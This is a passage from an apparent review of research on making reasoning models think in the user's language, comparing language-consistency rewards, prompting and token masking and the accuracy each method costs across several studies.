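The graphs show that language mixing was mild. The consistency axis starts at 0.86, so even the run without the reward apparently kept at least about 86% of its words in the target language, whereas Llama's Ukrainian run ended with 0.3%. AIME and LiveCodeBench are also English benchmarks, and English is probably one of this model's two best languages. A reward that removes stray Chinese from English traces doesn't force the model to give up its strongest way of reasoning, so one would expect only a small drop in scores.

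Removing such mixing might even help. *Logic-RL* (Xie and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model trained on logic puzzles was less accurate when its traces mixed languages. But this compares responses, not training runs, and a model may mix languages more on harder puzzles.

### Ukrainian and Korean

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* tested a language reward on a model that did switch away from its target language. Llama 3.2 reached 70.9% accuracy on Ukrainian arithmetic without the reward, 62.5% with the proportional version and 62.1% with the threshold version. It had started at about 54%, so either version of the reward roughly halved the gain from training.

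The abstract of the paper's first version gave an accuracy loss of 5 to 10 points. The revised version gives roughly 7 to 9 points for this one model and language. That range also includes the loss from a run with no language reward, in which the researchers discarded any response that was at least half English and sampled again until they had enough responses. This run kept 88.0% of the words in Ukrainian and reached an accuracy of 63.8%.

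Other changes to training had much the same result. The three runs with less random sampling reached 63.5% to 65.6% accuracy, with 81% to 82% of their words in Ukrainian. According to the paper, these runs did worse than the language reward, but in its results they were 1 to 3 points more accurate than the proportional reward, with about the same share of Ukrainian. Training on Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English problems together gave 63.5% accuracy, with 79.6% of words in Ukrainian. Adding only Korean did not help, and the model still answered Ukrainian questions in English.

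Every method that kept the model in Ukrainian left it with an accuracy between 62% and 66%. If the language reward had caused most of the drop in accuracy, the runs that stayed in Ukrainian without it should have scored much closer to 70.9%. The comparison is imperfect because less random sampling also makes it harder for a model to find better solutions in any language. Still, at most about 3 of the 8.4 points lost seem specific to the reward.

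The Korean result looks much better for the reward, but it comes from a weaker test. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, on Korean arithmetic and tested it on Korean questions from Global MMLU-Lite, a general-knowledge test. It scored 31.0% with the language reward and 31.5% without it. The share of Korean words was 75.2% with the reward and 71.6% without. This model had barely drifted on Korean arithmetic, so there was little drift for the reward to prevent. The test also has four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%, which leaves little room for any training method to show an effect.

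After harder training, the model scored 33.4% and wrote mostly English. This result doesn't show how much the language reward lowers the score, because the training problems differed too. Adding the reward to that harder training would have helped measure this, but the paper does not report such an experiment.

### A reward worth half the total

*Beyond English-Centric Training* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger drop in accuracy when the language reward had more weight. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on mathematics problems translated into German and tested it on competition problems in Chinese, French, English, German, Japanese and Spanish. When rewarded only for correct answers, the model averaged 61.4%. A prompt specifying which language to use lowered this to 60.5%. With both the prompt and a language reward, the average was 52.0%.

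The reward in that last run was

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}}$$

so a wrong answer in German earned as much as a right answer in English.

On German questions, the model's language consistency was 0.0% with the prompt alone and 99.9% with the reward. The 8.5-point drop from 60.5% to 52.0% therefore came with the change from English reasoning to German. The prompt alone had already lowered the score by 0.9 points without producing any German reasoning.

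Huang and colleagues also trained models on English and Chinese problems, which helps to separate the effect of the reward from that of the language.

| Training questions | Added control | Chinese consistency | German consistency | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | None | 89.0% | 96.2% | 55.7% |
| Chinese | None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| Chinese | Prompt | 99.6% | 97.3% | 53.7% |
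| German | None | 4.8% | 0.0% | 61.4% |
| German | Prompt | 52.4% | 0.0% | 60.5% |
| German | Prompt and reward | 99.8% | 99.9% | 52.0% |

Prompting the Chinese-trained model was enough to restore language consistency, and its accuracy fell by 7.6 points even though no language reward was used. The English-trained model mostly used the question's language without being prompted to, and it averaged 5.7 points less than the unconstrained German-trained model. The three models that kept to the question's language scored between 52.0% and 55.7%, while the three that mostly did not scored above 60%. A heavy language reward may have lowered accuracy further, since the run that used one scored lowest, but it scored only 1.7 points below the prompted Chinese-trained model.

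This also makes one of the paper's main findings less surprising. Huang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on German or Chinese problems produces better multilingual reasoning than training on English ones, and they suggest that German grammar may encourage more flexible strategies. On English problems, though, the English-trained and German-trained models scored almost the same (62.7% and 62.8%). On German problems, the English-trained model scored 50.9% while reasoning in German, and the German-trained model scored 60.7% without reasoning in German. The German-trained model had an incentive to learn to answer foreign questions in English, which training on English questions could not provide.

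Huang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about inconsistency, which they see as a way for the model to reach reasoning patterns it learned in pretraining. To support this, they compared the models' final-layer activations with those of the base model. The activations shifted more with the prompt, and more still with the reward, as accuracy fell. But this is an association across three settings, and switching a model's output from English to German would be expected to change its final-layer activations anyway.

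Their worked example concerns a bake sale that takes in 18, 40 and 35 dollars and costs 15. The model trained without the language reward reasons in English, apart from calling the biscuits *Kekse*, and correctly finds a profit of 78 dollars. The model trained with the reward reasons in German, uses a total of 91 instead of 93, and answers 76. A model might make small slips like this more often in a language it handles less well, but one example can't establish that.

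### M-Thinker

If most of the cost comes from weaker reasoning in the target language, a developer could try to improve that reasoning directly. M-Thinker, which Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Think Natively*, does this with its alignment reward, alongside a severe language penalty. The total reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format or language is wrong} \\ c\,(1 + a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

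where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *a* is an alignment score from 0 to 1. To pass the language check, both the trace and the answer must contain only the language of the question, according to a detector. A wrong answer in Thai therefore earns 0, a right one earns between 1 and 2, and anything in English earns −1 on a Thai question. Leaving Thai never pays.

For the alignment score, the model first solves the English version of the problem, and the developers pick one of its correct traces. DeepSeek-V3 then judges how closely the intermediate results in the Thai trace match those in the English one. In the bake-sale problem, a Thai trace with the intermediate results 18, 40 and 35 would score well. The English trace comes from the model itself, so it shows a method the model can already use.

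Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They trained on Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, and tested on MMATH, a set of 374 mathematics problems in ten languages. When rewarded for correctness alone, the smaller model solved an average of 50.0% of the problems in the five training languages, but never in the language of the question. M-Thinker, which adds a language reward, raised language consistency to 99.2% but lowered accuracy to 35.6%. The larger model solved 65.9% with correctness alone and 57.2% with M-Thinker, again with 99.2% consistency.

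The paper says that M-Thinker "almost overcomes the trade-off" between consistency and accuracy. It bases this on the results of a second round of training, after which the models gave correct answers in the right language on 42.5% and 61.7% of problems, compared with 34.8% and 58.6% correct in any language before training. But the trade-off should be measured against the same training without the language penalty, and a single round of training on correctness alone reached 50.0% and 65.9%. Even after two rounds, M-Thinker was 7.3 and 4.1 points behind.

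In the paper's ablations, removing only the language penalty from the smaller M-Thinker raised accuracy from 35.6% to 50.2% and reduced language consistency to zero. In runs without the alignment reward, adding the penalty lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 31.7%, the largest loss in any of these experiments. The alignment reward recovered about 4 of those 18.3 points. The second round of training recovered more, which suggests that the penalty lowers accuracy partly by slowing learning. The size of this effect is unclear because the comparison model had no second round.

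Zhang and colleagues also tested Mistral's language bonus of 0.1. With the bonus, the smaller model's consistency was 0% in all five languages, while the larger model's results varied by language.

| Language | Consistency with bonus | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy with bonus | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 99.1% | 66.8% | 61.5% | −5.3 |
| French | 99.5% | 65.7% | 57.9% | −7.8 |
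| Thai | 90.2% | 65.8% | 50.0% | −15.9 |
| Japanese | 91.2% | 66.1% | 47.0% | −19.1 |
| Korean | 0.0% | 65.2% | 66.9% | +1.7 |

All five rows come from the same pair of training runs, so the weight of the bonus cannot explain the differences between the rows. The model lost accuracy in the four languages it continued to reason in, but not in Korean, which it stopped reasoning in. This is probably the best evidence that the loss of accuracy depends on the language of reasoning.

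By the break-even arithmetic, a model trained with Mistral's weights should leave the target language if doing so raises its accuracy by more than about 11 points. The table's results for Portuguese and French fit this prediction, but those for Japanese and Thai do not, because the model stayed in both languages even though it lost more accuracy than that. One possible reason is that GRPO enlarges a small bonus whenever a group's answers are all right or all wrong, so the language bonus may have had more influence than its nominal weight implies. The accuracy lost by staying in the target language may also have been smaller on the training problems than on the test.

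English accuracy changed little. After one round, the smaller M-Thinker scored 55.0%, compared with 55.4% for the run rewarded only for correctness, and the larger one scored 67.9%, compared with 69.2%. Language consistency also carried over to Spanish and Vietnamese, which were not training languages. It carried over much less to Arabic in the smaller model, where it was 33.3% after one round and 11.0% after two.

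M-Thinker relies heavily on other models. DeepSeek-V3 translates the questions and judges alignment throughout training, and a version of R1 supplies about 20,000 traces in the five languages for a cold start. The judge matters most. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the alignment reward no longer helped. Leaving out the cold start lowered accuracy by only 2 points and did not affect consistency.

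Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) add a third model, with 4 billion parameters, in the version published at the ACL conference. They also specify that the runs with correctness alone and with Mistral's weights started from the same fine-tuned model as M-Thinker, so a different starting point does not explain the gap between them.

### Changing language gradually

Wang, Liu and colleagues tried to avoid the loss by having the model switch from English gradually. For the cold start, they translated 30% of the lines in English reasoning traces into the target language. They then raised the threshold for the language bonus over the course of reinforcement learning.

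GRPO penalizes the model for moving away from the reference copy, which hinders this plan because changing language is a large change in behavior. The researchers therefore replace the reference copy with the current model whenever the distance between them exceeds a set limit. They call the method Progressive Code-Switching, after the linguistic term for alternating between languages.

They trained base versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the same five languages as M-Thinker. The next table gives averages over those languages, calculated from the published MMATH scores. Consistency is the share of lines in the target language, and the last column in each group counts correct answers with at least 90% of their lines in that language.

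| Training | 4B: consistency | 4B: accuracy | 4B: both | 8B: consistency | 8B: accuracy | 8B: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.0% | 32.9% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 40.0% | 0.1% |
| Plain language bonus of 0.1 | 93.3% | 26.8% | 20.2% | 98.2% | 31.8% | 30.2% |
| M-Thinker, reproduced | 86.4% | 35.2% | 23.4% | 93.6% | 38.8% | 34.0% |
| Progressive Code-Switching | 97.5% | 33.0% | 32.3% | 97.6% | 38.3% | 37.1% |

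The plain bonus lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on the smaller model and 8.2 on the larger one. Progressive Code-Switching did not lower accuracy on the smaller model and lowered it by 1.8 points on the larger one, with language consistency above 97% on both. On an easier set of mathematics questions, it scored about 2 points below the runs rewarded only for correctness, while the plain bonus lost 6.8 points on the smaller model and 4.1 on the larger. Of the methods tested, Progressive Code-Switching comes closest to preserving both accuracy and language consistency.

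The results varied by language. In Korean, Progressive Code-Switching still lost 4.5 points on the smaller model and 5.0 on the larger one. On the smaller model, gains of 2 to 3 points in French and Portuguese offset this loss in the average.

Relative to training on correctness alone, M-Thinker's accuracy was higher in this reproduction than in the original, but its language was less consistent, and some of its traces contained English and Chinese that the language detector missed. As a result, its score for answers that are both correct and consistent is far below its accuracy, particularly on the smaller model.

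The models trained with Progressive Code-Switching and those rewarded for correctness alone had different cold starts, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the reward. The correctness-only models were first fine-tuned on 500,000 English examples and 50,000 traces that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote in the five languages. This fine-tuning badly damaged performance in some languages. The 4-billion-parameter model fell into repetition in Japanese and solved only 7.7% of the MMATH problems before reinforcement learning. Some of the advantage of Progressive Code-Switching may come from avoiding that damage.

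The gradual schedule also seems to matter, since the version that rewarded the share of target-language lines from the start was only slightly more accurate than the plain bonus. Wang, Liu and colleagues show this in training curves and give no final scores.

Their method needs less supervision than M-Thinker. It uses a translator for part of each English trace and an ordinary language detector during training, but it does not need a stronger model to write or judge traces in the target language. It still depends on good English traces. The researchers did not test context lengths of 16,000 tokens or more. A length limit could penalize languages that need more tokens to express the same reasoning, since the model may run out of space before it reaches an answer.

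One result suggests that a language reward can reduce accuracy even in English. Adding the plain bonus for language lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on English MMATH problems from 46.1% to 39.8%. The model trained on correctness alone had reasoned mostly in English on questions in every language, so it had more practice reasoning in English. Progressive Code-Switching, which also begins with mostly English traces, scored 45.0%.

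### The results side by side

Changes are in percentage points, calculated before rounding. The consistency figures are not directly comparable across studies, because some measure the share of words or lines and others measure the share of responses.

| Source | Model | Language tested | Language reward | Consistency, without → with | Accuracy, without → with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
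| Guo and colleagues | Distilled Qwen, 7B | English benchmarks | Word share, weight not stated | Gradual decline → stable | Curves only | Mathematics comparable, coding slightly lower |
| *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* | Llama 3.2, 3B | Ukrainian | 0.5 × word share | 0.3% → 81.6% | 70.9% → 62.5% | −8.4 |
| Same | Llama 3.2, 3B | Ukrainian | 0.5 above a threshold | 0.3% → 85.0% | 70.9% → 62.1% | −8.8 |
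| Same | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Korean, general knowledge | 0.5, type not stated | 71.6% → 75.2% | 31.5% → 31.0% | −0.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 3B | Six languages, trained on German | Half the total, plus prompt | 0.0% → 99.9% (German) | 61.4% → 52.0% | −9.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Five languages | 0.1 bonus | 0.0% → 0.0% | 50.0% → 46.8% | −3.2 |
| Same | Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Five languages | −1 penalty | 0.0% → 99.2% | 50.0% → 31.7% | −18.3 |
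| Same | Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Five languages | −1 penalty, alignment reward in both runs | 0.0% → 99.2% | 50.2% → 35.6% | −14.6 |
| Same | Distilled Qwen, 7B | Five languages | 0.1 bonus | 0.0% → 76.0% | 65.9% → 56.6% | −9.3 |
| Same | Distilled Qwen, 7B | Five languages | −1 penalty, plus alignment reward | 0.0% → 99.2% | 65.9% → 57.2% | −8.8 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | Five languages | 0.1 bonus | 1.0% → 93.3% | 32.9% → 26.8% | −6.1 |
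| Same | Qwen3, 8B | Five languages | 0.1 bonus | 7.3% → 98.2% | 40.0% → 31.8% | −8.2 |
| Same | Qwen3, 4B | Five languages | 0.1 bonus, rising threshold, different cold start | 1.0% → 97.5% | 32.9% → 33.0% | +0.1 |
| Same | Qwen3, 8B | Five languages | 0.1 bonus, rising threshold, different cold start | 7.3% → 97.6% | 40.0% → 38.3% | −1.8 |

The weight of the language reward is a poor predictor of how much a model's score drops. On models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, scores fell by 6 to 10 points when a bonus of 0.1, a reward worth half the total or a penalty of −1 brought a model back from English. The narrow range is partly luck, because the tests differ in difficulty. But if weight were the main cause, the reward worth half the total should have lowered scores far more than the bonus of 0.1. Weight seems to matter mainly for whether the model stays in the target language at all, as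 the failed bonus on the 1.5-billion-parameter model shows.

That failed bonus also gives a rough idea of the noise. The two runs both ended at 0% consistency, but their accuracies differed by 3.2 points. The bonus may have affected learning before the model abandoned the target languages, but two runs with identical rewards could also differ by that much. Most of these studies tested each trained model several times, which reduces the noise from sampling answers, but none reports repeating the training. The losses of 8 points or more are probably real, but the 1.8 points that Progressive Code-Switching lost on the larger model and DeepSeek's slight drop in coding could easily be due to chance.

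## Forcing one language without retraining

A language reward changes what a model learns as well as the language it writes in, so comparing training runs can't easily separate the two effects. Researchers can instead force a trained model to reason in one language and measure how its accuracy changes. The simplest way is to instruct the model in the prompt to think in Spanish, for example, but it may not comply. Researchers can also write the first few words of the reasoning trace in Spanish and let the model continue, though it may drift into another language. Constrained decoding is the strictest method because it prevents the model from generating tokens from other languages.

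### Instructions and opening words

In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the first two methods on six open models, four distilled from R1 and two from the Skywork-OR1 series. Their test has 370 questions in 11 languages, drawn from the graduate-level science test GPQA, the grade-school arithmetic set MGSM and AIME. In one condition, the prompt told the model which language to think in. In the other, they also began the trace with a sentence in the target language, such as the Spanish for "By request, I will start thinking in Spanish". A model predicts each token from the text before it, so a Spanish opening makes a Spanish continuation more likely.

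Instructions alone often failed to make models think in the requested language. On AIME problems, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model used the requested language in only 46.3% of traces. Failure rates did not correspond to how much text exists in a language. When asked in French to think in French, the model thought in English 96.7% of the time, but when asked in Telugu to think in Telugu, it complied 96.7% of the time. When asked in Japanese to think in Japanese, it mostly wrote Chinese, which native speakers confirmed by reading the traces.

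Opening words worked much better, but accuracy usually fell. Each cell gives the result with an instruction, then with an opening.

| Model | Requested language used, AIME | Accuracy, AIME | Accuracy, GPQA | Accuracy, MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 1.5B | 49.0% → 86.6% | 4.8% → 2.7% | 10.5% → 6.9% | 28.6% → 21.8% |
| Distilled R1, 7B | 48.5% → 90.7% | 17.4% → 8.3% | 25.5% → 19.2% | 50.5% → 48.9% |
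| Distilled R1, 14B | 40.9% → 95.9% | 27.2% → 14.4% | 40.5% → 29.1% | 68.1% → 63.9% |
| Distilled R1, 32B | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% | 40.3% → 33.4% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 27.6% → 84.1% | 31.2% → 17.2% | 26.6% → 23.4% | 57.3% → 51.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% | 53.6% → 39.8% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

Qi and colleagues write that the loss shrinks as models get larger. On AIME, the two 32-billion-parameter models did lose the smallest proportion of their original scores, about a third each. But the loss did not shrink in percentage points, since the smallest model lost 2.1 points and the larger Skywork model lost 15.2. The only gain in the table was on MGSM, where the larger distilled model's accuracy rose by 1.5 points. That model already used the requested language in 94.0% of traces, so the opening had little left to change.

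These averages appear to cover every pairing of question language and reasoning language, including English questions that the model had to reason about in Telugu. Few users would want that, so the table isn't a direct estimate of how much accuracy is lost by answering people in their own language. The researchers show accuracy for each pairing only in a heatmap, where reasoning in English is most accurate even on questions in other languages. They also capped responses at about 16,400 tokens, which may have cut off some traces in languages that need more tokens.

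### Newer models

Later studies of instructions and openings found a similar tradeoff. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), which used exam questions, every model complied less than 20% of the time when told to think in Bengali or Yoruba. Openings almost always made the models reason in Yoruba, but accuracy dropped substantially.

Larger models keep to the requested languages more often. *x1* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 models did so on Swahili arithmetic 26.4% of the time with 4 billion parameters, 49.6% with 14 billion and 64.0% with 32 billion. Training these models further on text they had written themselves barely changed the rates (23.6%, 54.4% and 64.8%), presumably because that text contained the same lapses.

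Telling a model to reason in a weaker language might also disrupt its answer. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this by instructing models to reason and answer in a target language on tasks of increasing difficulty. Several small reasoning models, including OLMo-3-7B-Think, stopped answering in the right language as the tasks got harder, while models without reasoning training stayed fairly stable. Letting the models choose the reasoning language did not reliably keep their answers in the target language. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, for example, still fell below the study's consistency threshold in seven of eight languages.

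*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) concludes from this line of work that controlling the language at inference works only where a model can already sustain long reasoning in that language. Prompts make such reasoning more likely but don't teach it. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' experiment, in which the same kind of prompt restored German reasoning in one trained model and had no effect on another. The paper also cites a study by Tam and colleagues, who found that requiring models to reason in the language of the question lowers accuracy on heavy reasoning but helps on questions about local culture, a benefit that mathematics tests alone would miss.

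*ExpLang* (2026) points out that when a model is forced to reason in one language, traces that slip back into English inflate its score. Suppose 60 of 100 traces stay in Swahili and 30 of those reach the right answer, while the other 40 slip into English and 32 of those are right. The raw accuracy is 62%. *ExpLang* proposes two corrections: counting only the compliant traces, which gives 50%, or treating every lapse as an error, which gives 30%. Only the 50% figure measures how well the model reasons in Swahili, and even that may be too high if the model slips into English mainly on hard questions.

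Formatting can make the loss look larger than it is. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a model trained to reason in Greek. The model left out the answer line in 70% of its Greek responses, against 5% of its English ones, so the scoring program could not find the result even though the reasoning was there. The researchers had at one point believed that reasoning in Greek was worse, but they withdrew the claim when the difference shrank to 1.4 percentage points, well within the noise. Qi and colleagues score only answers inside a box, so missing boxes could account for some of their losses too.

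### How token masking works

At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Token masking sets the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they again add up to 1. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token *t* is

$$\tilde{p}(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)}$$

In the Chinese trace, QwQ-32B-Preview uses the English word "undefined" to explain what a division becomes. Suppose the model gives that word a probability of 0.6, two Chinese alternatives 0.2 and 0.1, and a comma 0.1. Masking English raises the remaining three probabilities to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The model writes the first Chinese alternative and reads it as part of the text at the next step, where the program applies the mask again.

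Deciding what to forbid is the difficult part, since a ban on all Latin letters would also remove the formulas. Li and colleagues wrote a program that treats everything between an opening bracket and its closing bracket as mathematics. Their rules for detecting English also exempt function names such as "sin", single letters, and short strings of capitals that probably name a triangle. Some Chinese characters could be missed because the model writes them as two tokens, neither of which is a character by itself, so the program looks for those pairs.

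The mask can apply throughout the response, which keeps it all in one language. It can also apply at a single point, either to block a switch the model was about to make or to force one where the model would have continued in the same language.

### Chinese problems without English

With English masked, QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on the Chinese version of MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, from 90.6% to about 85.0%, a net loss of 28 problems out of 500. Li and colleagues' paired t-test across problems gave *p* = 0.0017, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Under greedy decoding, the mask should not change a response that contains no English without it. The whole loss therefore falls on the 77.4% of responses that contained a switch, and accuracy on those fell by about 7 points.

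The model switched languages much less often on English questions, in only three of 500 responses (0.6%), so a ban on Chinese could change the score by at most 0.6 points. The researchers show the masked scores for English questions only as bars in a chart and claim a significant difference only for Chinese questions.

Li and colleagues found the reverse on the 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. The model did better in Chinese than in English on these problems, and blocking English further raised its score on the Chinese version.

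### Predicting which switches help

If some language switches help and others hurt, a program that could tell them apart might improve accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to make this distinction using the larger model's internal activations at a possible switching point.

To label the training examples, they ran the model twice from the same point, once with the switch and once without. A switch was beneficial if only the version with it reached the right answer, harmful if only the version without it did, and neutral if the result was the same. They tested the switches the model made by itself, and added forced ones at points where both languages were likely. They found those points with a weighted entropy,

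$$H = -(p_{en} + p_{ch})\,(p'_{en} \log_2 p'_{en} + p'_{ch} \log_2 p'_{ch})$$

where *p*_en and *p*_ch are the probabilities that the next token is English or Chinese, and the primed versions are the same two numbers rescaled to add up to 1. If each language has a probability of 0.3 and the rest belongs to symbols, *H* is 0.6. If English has 0.55 and Chinese 0.05, *H* falls to about 0.25.

The probe takes activations from five layers, along with this entropy, the direction of the switch and whether the switch was natural or forced. One part controls whether to block natural switches and another whether to force new ones. Most switches are neutral, so training gives neutral examples a tenth of the weight of the others. It also treats a switch as more likely to be beneficial if the model needed many more tokens without it. During decoding, the probe applies the mask only where it predicts an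 improvement.

About two thirds of the probe's interventions on the Gaokao problems added English, although Chinese was the stronger language for these problems. In one solution, the model had just written "in standard notation" in English, and the probe made it use "notation" again in the next sentence instead of a Chinese word meaning "expression".

Guiding the model with the probe raised its score by an average of 2.92 percentage points on the Gaokao problems and 1.62 on MATH500 across five random splits into training and test problems. Each Gaokao test set had only about 24 problems, a fifth of the 118, so one problem is worth roughly 4 points and the average gain is less than one extra problem per split. The largest gain on AIME 2024 was 3.33 points, or one problem out of 30.

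The researchers' own scoring of the probe's decisions also gives reason for doubt. The score adds 1 for each harmful switch blocked or beneficial one forced, and subtracts 1 for each beneficial switch blocked or harmful one forced. On Gaokao problems, where accuracy rose most, the score averaged 0.00014 over all switching points, with a standard deviation of 0.0040 between splits, so the probe's good and bad decisions roughly cancelled out.

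Another weakness of the labels is that changing one word in a greedy response can change everything after it, so some answers will flip for reasons unrelated to language. Li and colleagues do not report a control that forces a different word in the same language. Without one, the 241 helpful and 204 harmful switches in their MATH500 test data are hard to distinguish from random disturbance. On the Gaokao problems, helpful switches outnumbered harmful ones by 382 to 268, yet banning English altogether improved the score, so the effect of a ban evidently isn't the sum of the effects of single switches.

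### Restricting traces to one script

Wang, Lange and colleagues masked whole scripts instead of languages, which is simpler because Unicode assigns characters to scripts. They used the knights-and-knaves puzzles to test three models distilled from R1: a 70-billion-parameter Llama and two Qwen models with 32 and 14 billion parameters. They masked only the trace, so the models could write the answer in any script.

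Allowing only Latin script raised all three models' accuracy on Hindi, Arabic and Japanese puzzles. The Llama model rose from 33% to 71% on Hindi, from 34% to 55% on Arabic and from 31% to 64% on Japanese. The larger Qwen rose from 39% to 60% on Hindi, from 35% to 49% on Arabic and from 41% to 56% on Japanese. The smaller Qwen rose from 32% to 46% on Hindi, from 25% to 32% on Arabic and from 25% to 38% on Japanese. The next table gives averages over the three models. Han is the script of Chinese, and Japanese uses it alongside its own characters.

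| Question | No mask | Own script | Latin | Han | Latin and Han | Own, Latin and Han |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% | 40% | 44% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% | 57% | 48% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% | 45% | 35% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% | 82% | 82% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% | 71% | 71% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% | 66% | 66% |

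Scores on English, French and Chinese questions barely fell when the reasoning trace stayed in the question's script, but fell by 10 to 26 points when the trace had to use the other script.

The last column casts doubt on some of the gains. A mask that allows a language's own script as well as Latin and Han permits almost everything these models normally write, so it should give about the same score as no mask. The two scores are within 2 points of each other for every model in English, French and Chinese, but they often differ by more in Arabic and Hindi. Under this loose mask, the Llama model's score on Hindi puzzles rose from 33% to 66%, and the larger Qwen's score on Arabic rose from 35% to 66%.

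Something other than the choice of script must have changed. About a quarter of the Llama model's unmasked Hindi traces never reached an answer and so counted as wrong. A mask might have prevented that, but even if all of those traces had been right, the score would have reached only 59%. The mask may also have blocked tokens that hold only part of a character. That would make Hindi difficult to write at all and could help explain the 5% score for Hindi in its own script. Wang, Lange and colleagues don't discuss either possibility.

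The average gain from Latin script is about 2 points for Arabic, 11 for Hindi and 18 for Japanese when measured against the loose mask instead of no mask. Latin script still helps, but the doubling of Hindi accuracy probably overstates the benefit of changing language.

### A useful mixture or a stronger language

Both papers treat their results as a reason not to suppress language mixing. Li and colleagues go further and call mixing a "strategic reasoning behavior". But a model forced to reason in Chinese loses the use of English as well as the ability to mix the two. If mixing itself helps, reasoning in both languages should work better than reasoning in either one alone.

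There is little evidence that mixing languages beats using the better single language. On MATH500, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 85.0% on Chinese questions when restricted to Chinese, 90.6% when it mixed languages, and 92.6% on English questions, which it answered almost entirely in English. On the Gaokao problems, Chinese only scored highest, followed by the mixture and then English. The better single language beat the model's default mixture in both cases, though the English scores come from English versions of the questions, so the wording differs too. The probe's mixture did beat Chinese only on the Gaokao problems, but by less than one problem per split.

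Permitting both Latin and Han in the puzzles did not help either. The models scored lower on Arabic, Hindi and Japanese questions than with Latin alone. The one exception among script combinations was the larger Qwen, which reached 81% on Arabic puzzles when it could use Arabic and Han, compared with 37% for Arabic alone and 45% for Han alone. Wang, Lange and colleagues describe combinations that include the question's own script as suboptimal and do not comment on this result. The other two models scored 31% and 38% under the same mask, so the 81% may be a quirk of one model or of the masking.

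### From forced output to training

The losses from masking probably overstate those that a language reward would cause. The mask removes technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity", for which the model may lack a reliable Chinese equivalent. It also acts one token at a time, so a model can build a sentence around "undefined" and have to switch to a less likely ending when it reaches that word. Nothing in training prepared the model for this, and the awkward phrase stays in the trace. A model trained with a language reward could learn the Chinese term, or learn to phrase the sentence differently from the start. Li and colleagues acknowledge that hard masking may itself lower performance.

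DeepSeek's training comparison fits this view. Its language reward removed fairly mild mixing and left mathematics scores comparable, whereas masking the 4.28% of tokens that QwQ-32B-Preview wrote in English lowered its score by 5.6 points. The two experiments used different models, and DeepSeek tested on English problems, so the contrast is only suggestive. The Gaokao result shows that masking doesn't always do net harm.

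Forcing a language could also understate how much a language reward hurts reasoning. The mask is applied after the model has learned to reason while free to use any language, so it only affects how the model expresses that skill. A language reward acts throughout training and can slow learning, as several training experiments suggest.

Qi and colleagues come closer to testing this, because they also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on 100 or 250 machine-translated reasoning traces in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The table shows results on questions in the same language as the training traces. Each cell gives the result before fine-tuning, after 100 traces and after 250.

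| Language | Requested language used, AIME | Accuracy, AIME | Requested language used, MGSM | Accuracy, MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 73.3% → 93.3% → 98.9% | 8.3% → 4.4% → 4.4% | 93.5% → 99.2% → 99.7% | 50.0% → 51.6% → 46.1% |
| Thai | 39.5% → 100% → 100% | 14.5% → 5.6% → 6.1% | 88.5% → 99.3% → 99.9% | 50.0% → 47.2% → 54.0% |
| Telugu | 54.4% → 100% → 100% | 8.9% → 0.0% → 0.6% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 24.4% → 10.8% → 10.1% |

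On AIME, the opening words had cut this model's accuracy by about half on average. Fine-tuning cut it by slightly less than half in Japanese, by about 60% in Thai and almost to zero in Telugu. But fine-tuning also did damage that a change of language can't explain. On arithmetic problems in Telugu, the model was already reasoning in Telugu every time, and training on a small set of translated traces still cut its accuracy by more than half. Reinforcement learning on the model's own traces, with a check of each answer, might avoid that damage.

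*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) presents polyGRPO, a version of the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO that has the model reason in several languages. Starting the trained model's traces with one word in the user's language, such as "D'accord" for French or "Sawa" for Swahili, made it keep to that language much more often and lowered accuracy only slightly. A variant trained to reason in the language of the question was also more consistent in most languages, but it lost accuracy, especially in languages with little training text. The accuracy lost by forcing a language is therefore not always an upper limit on what training would lose. A direct test would apply masking to a model, train the same model with a language reward until it was equally consistent, and compare the accuracy lost each way on the same questions.

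## Experiments on format and tag rewards

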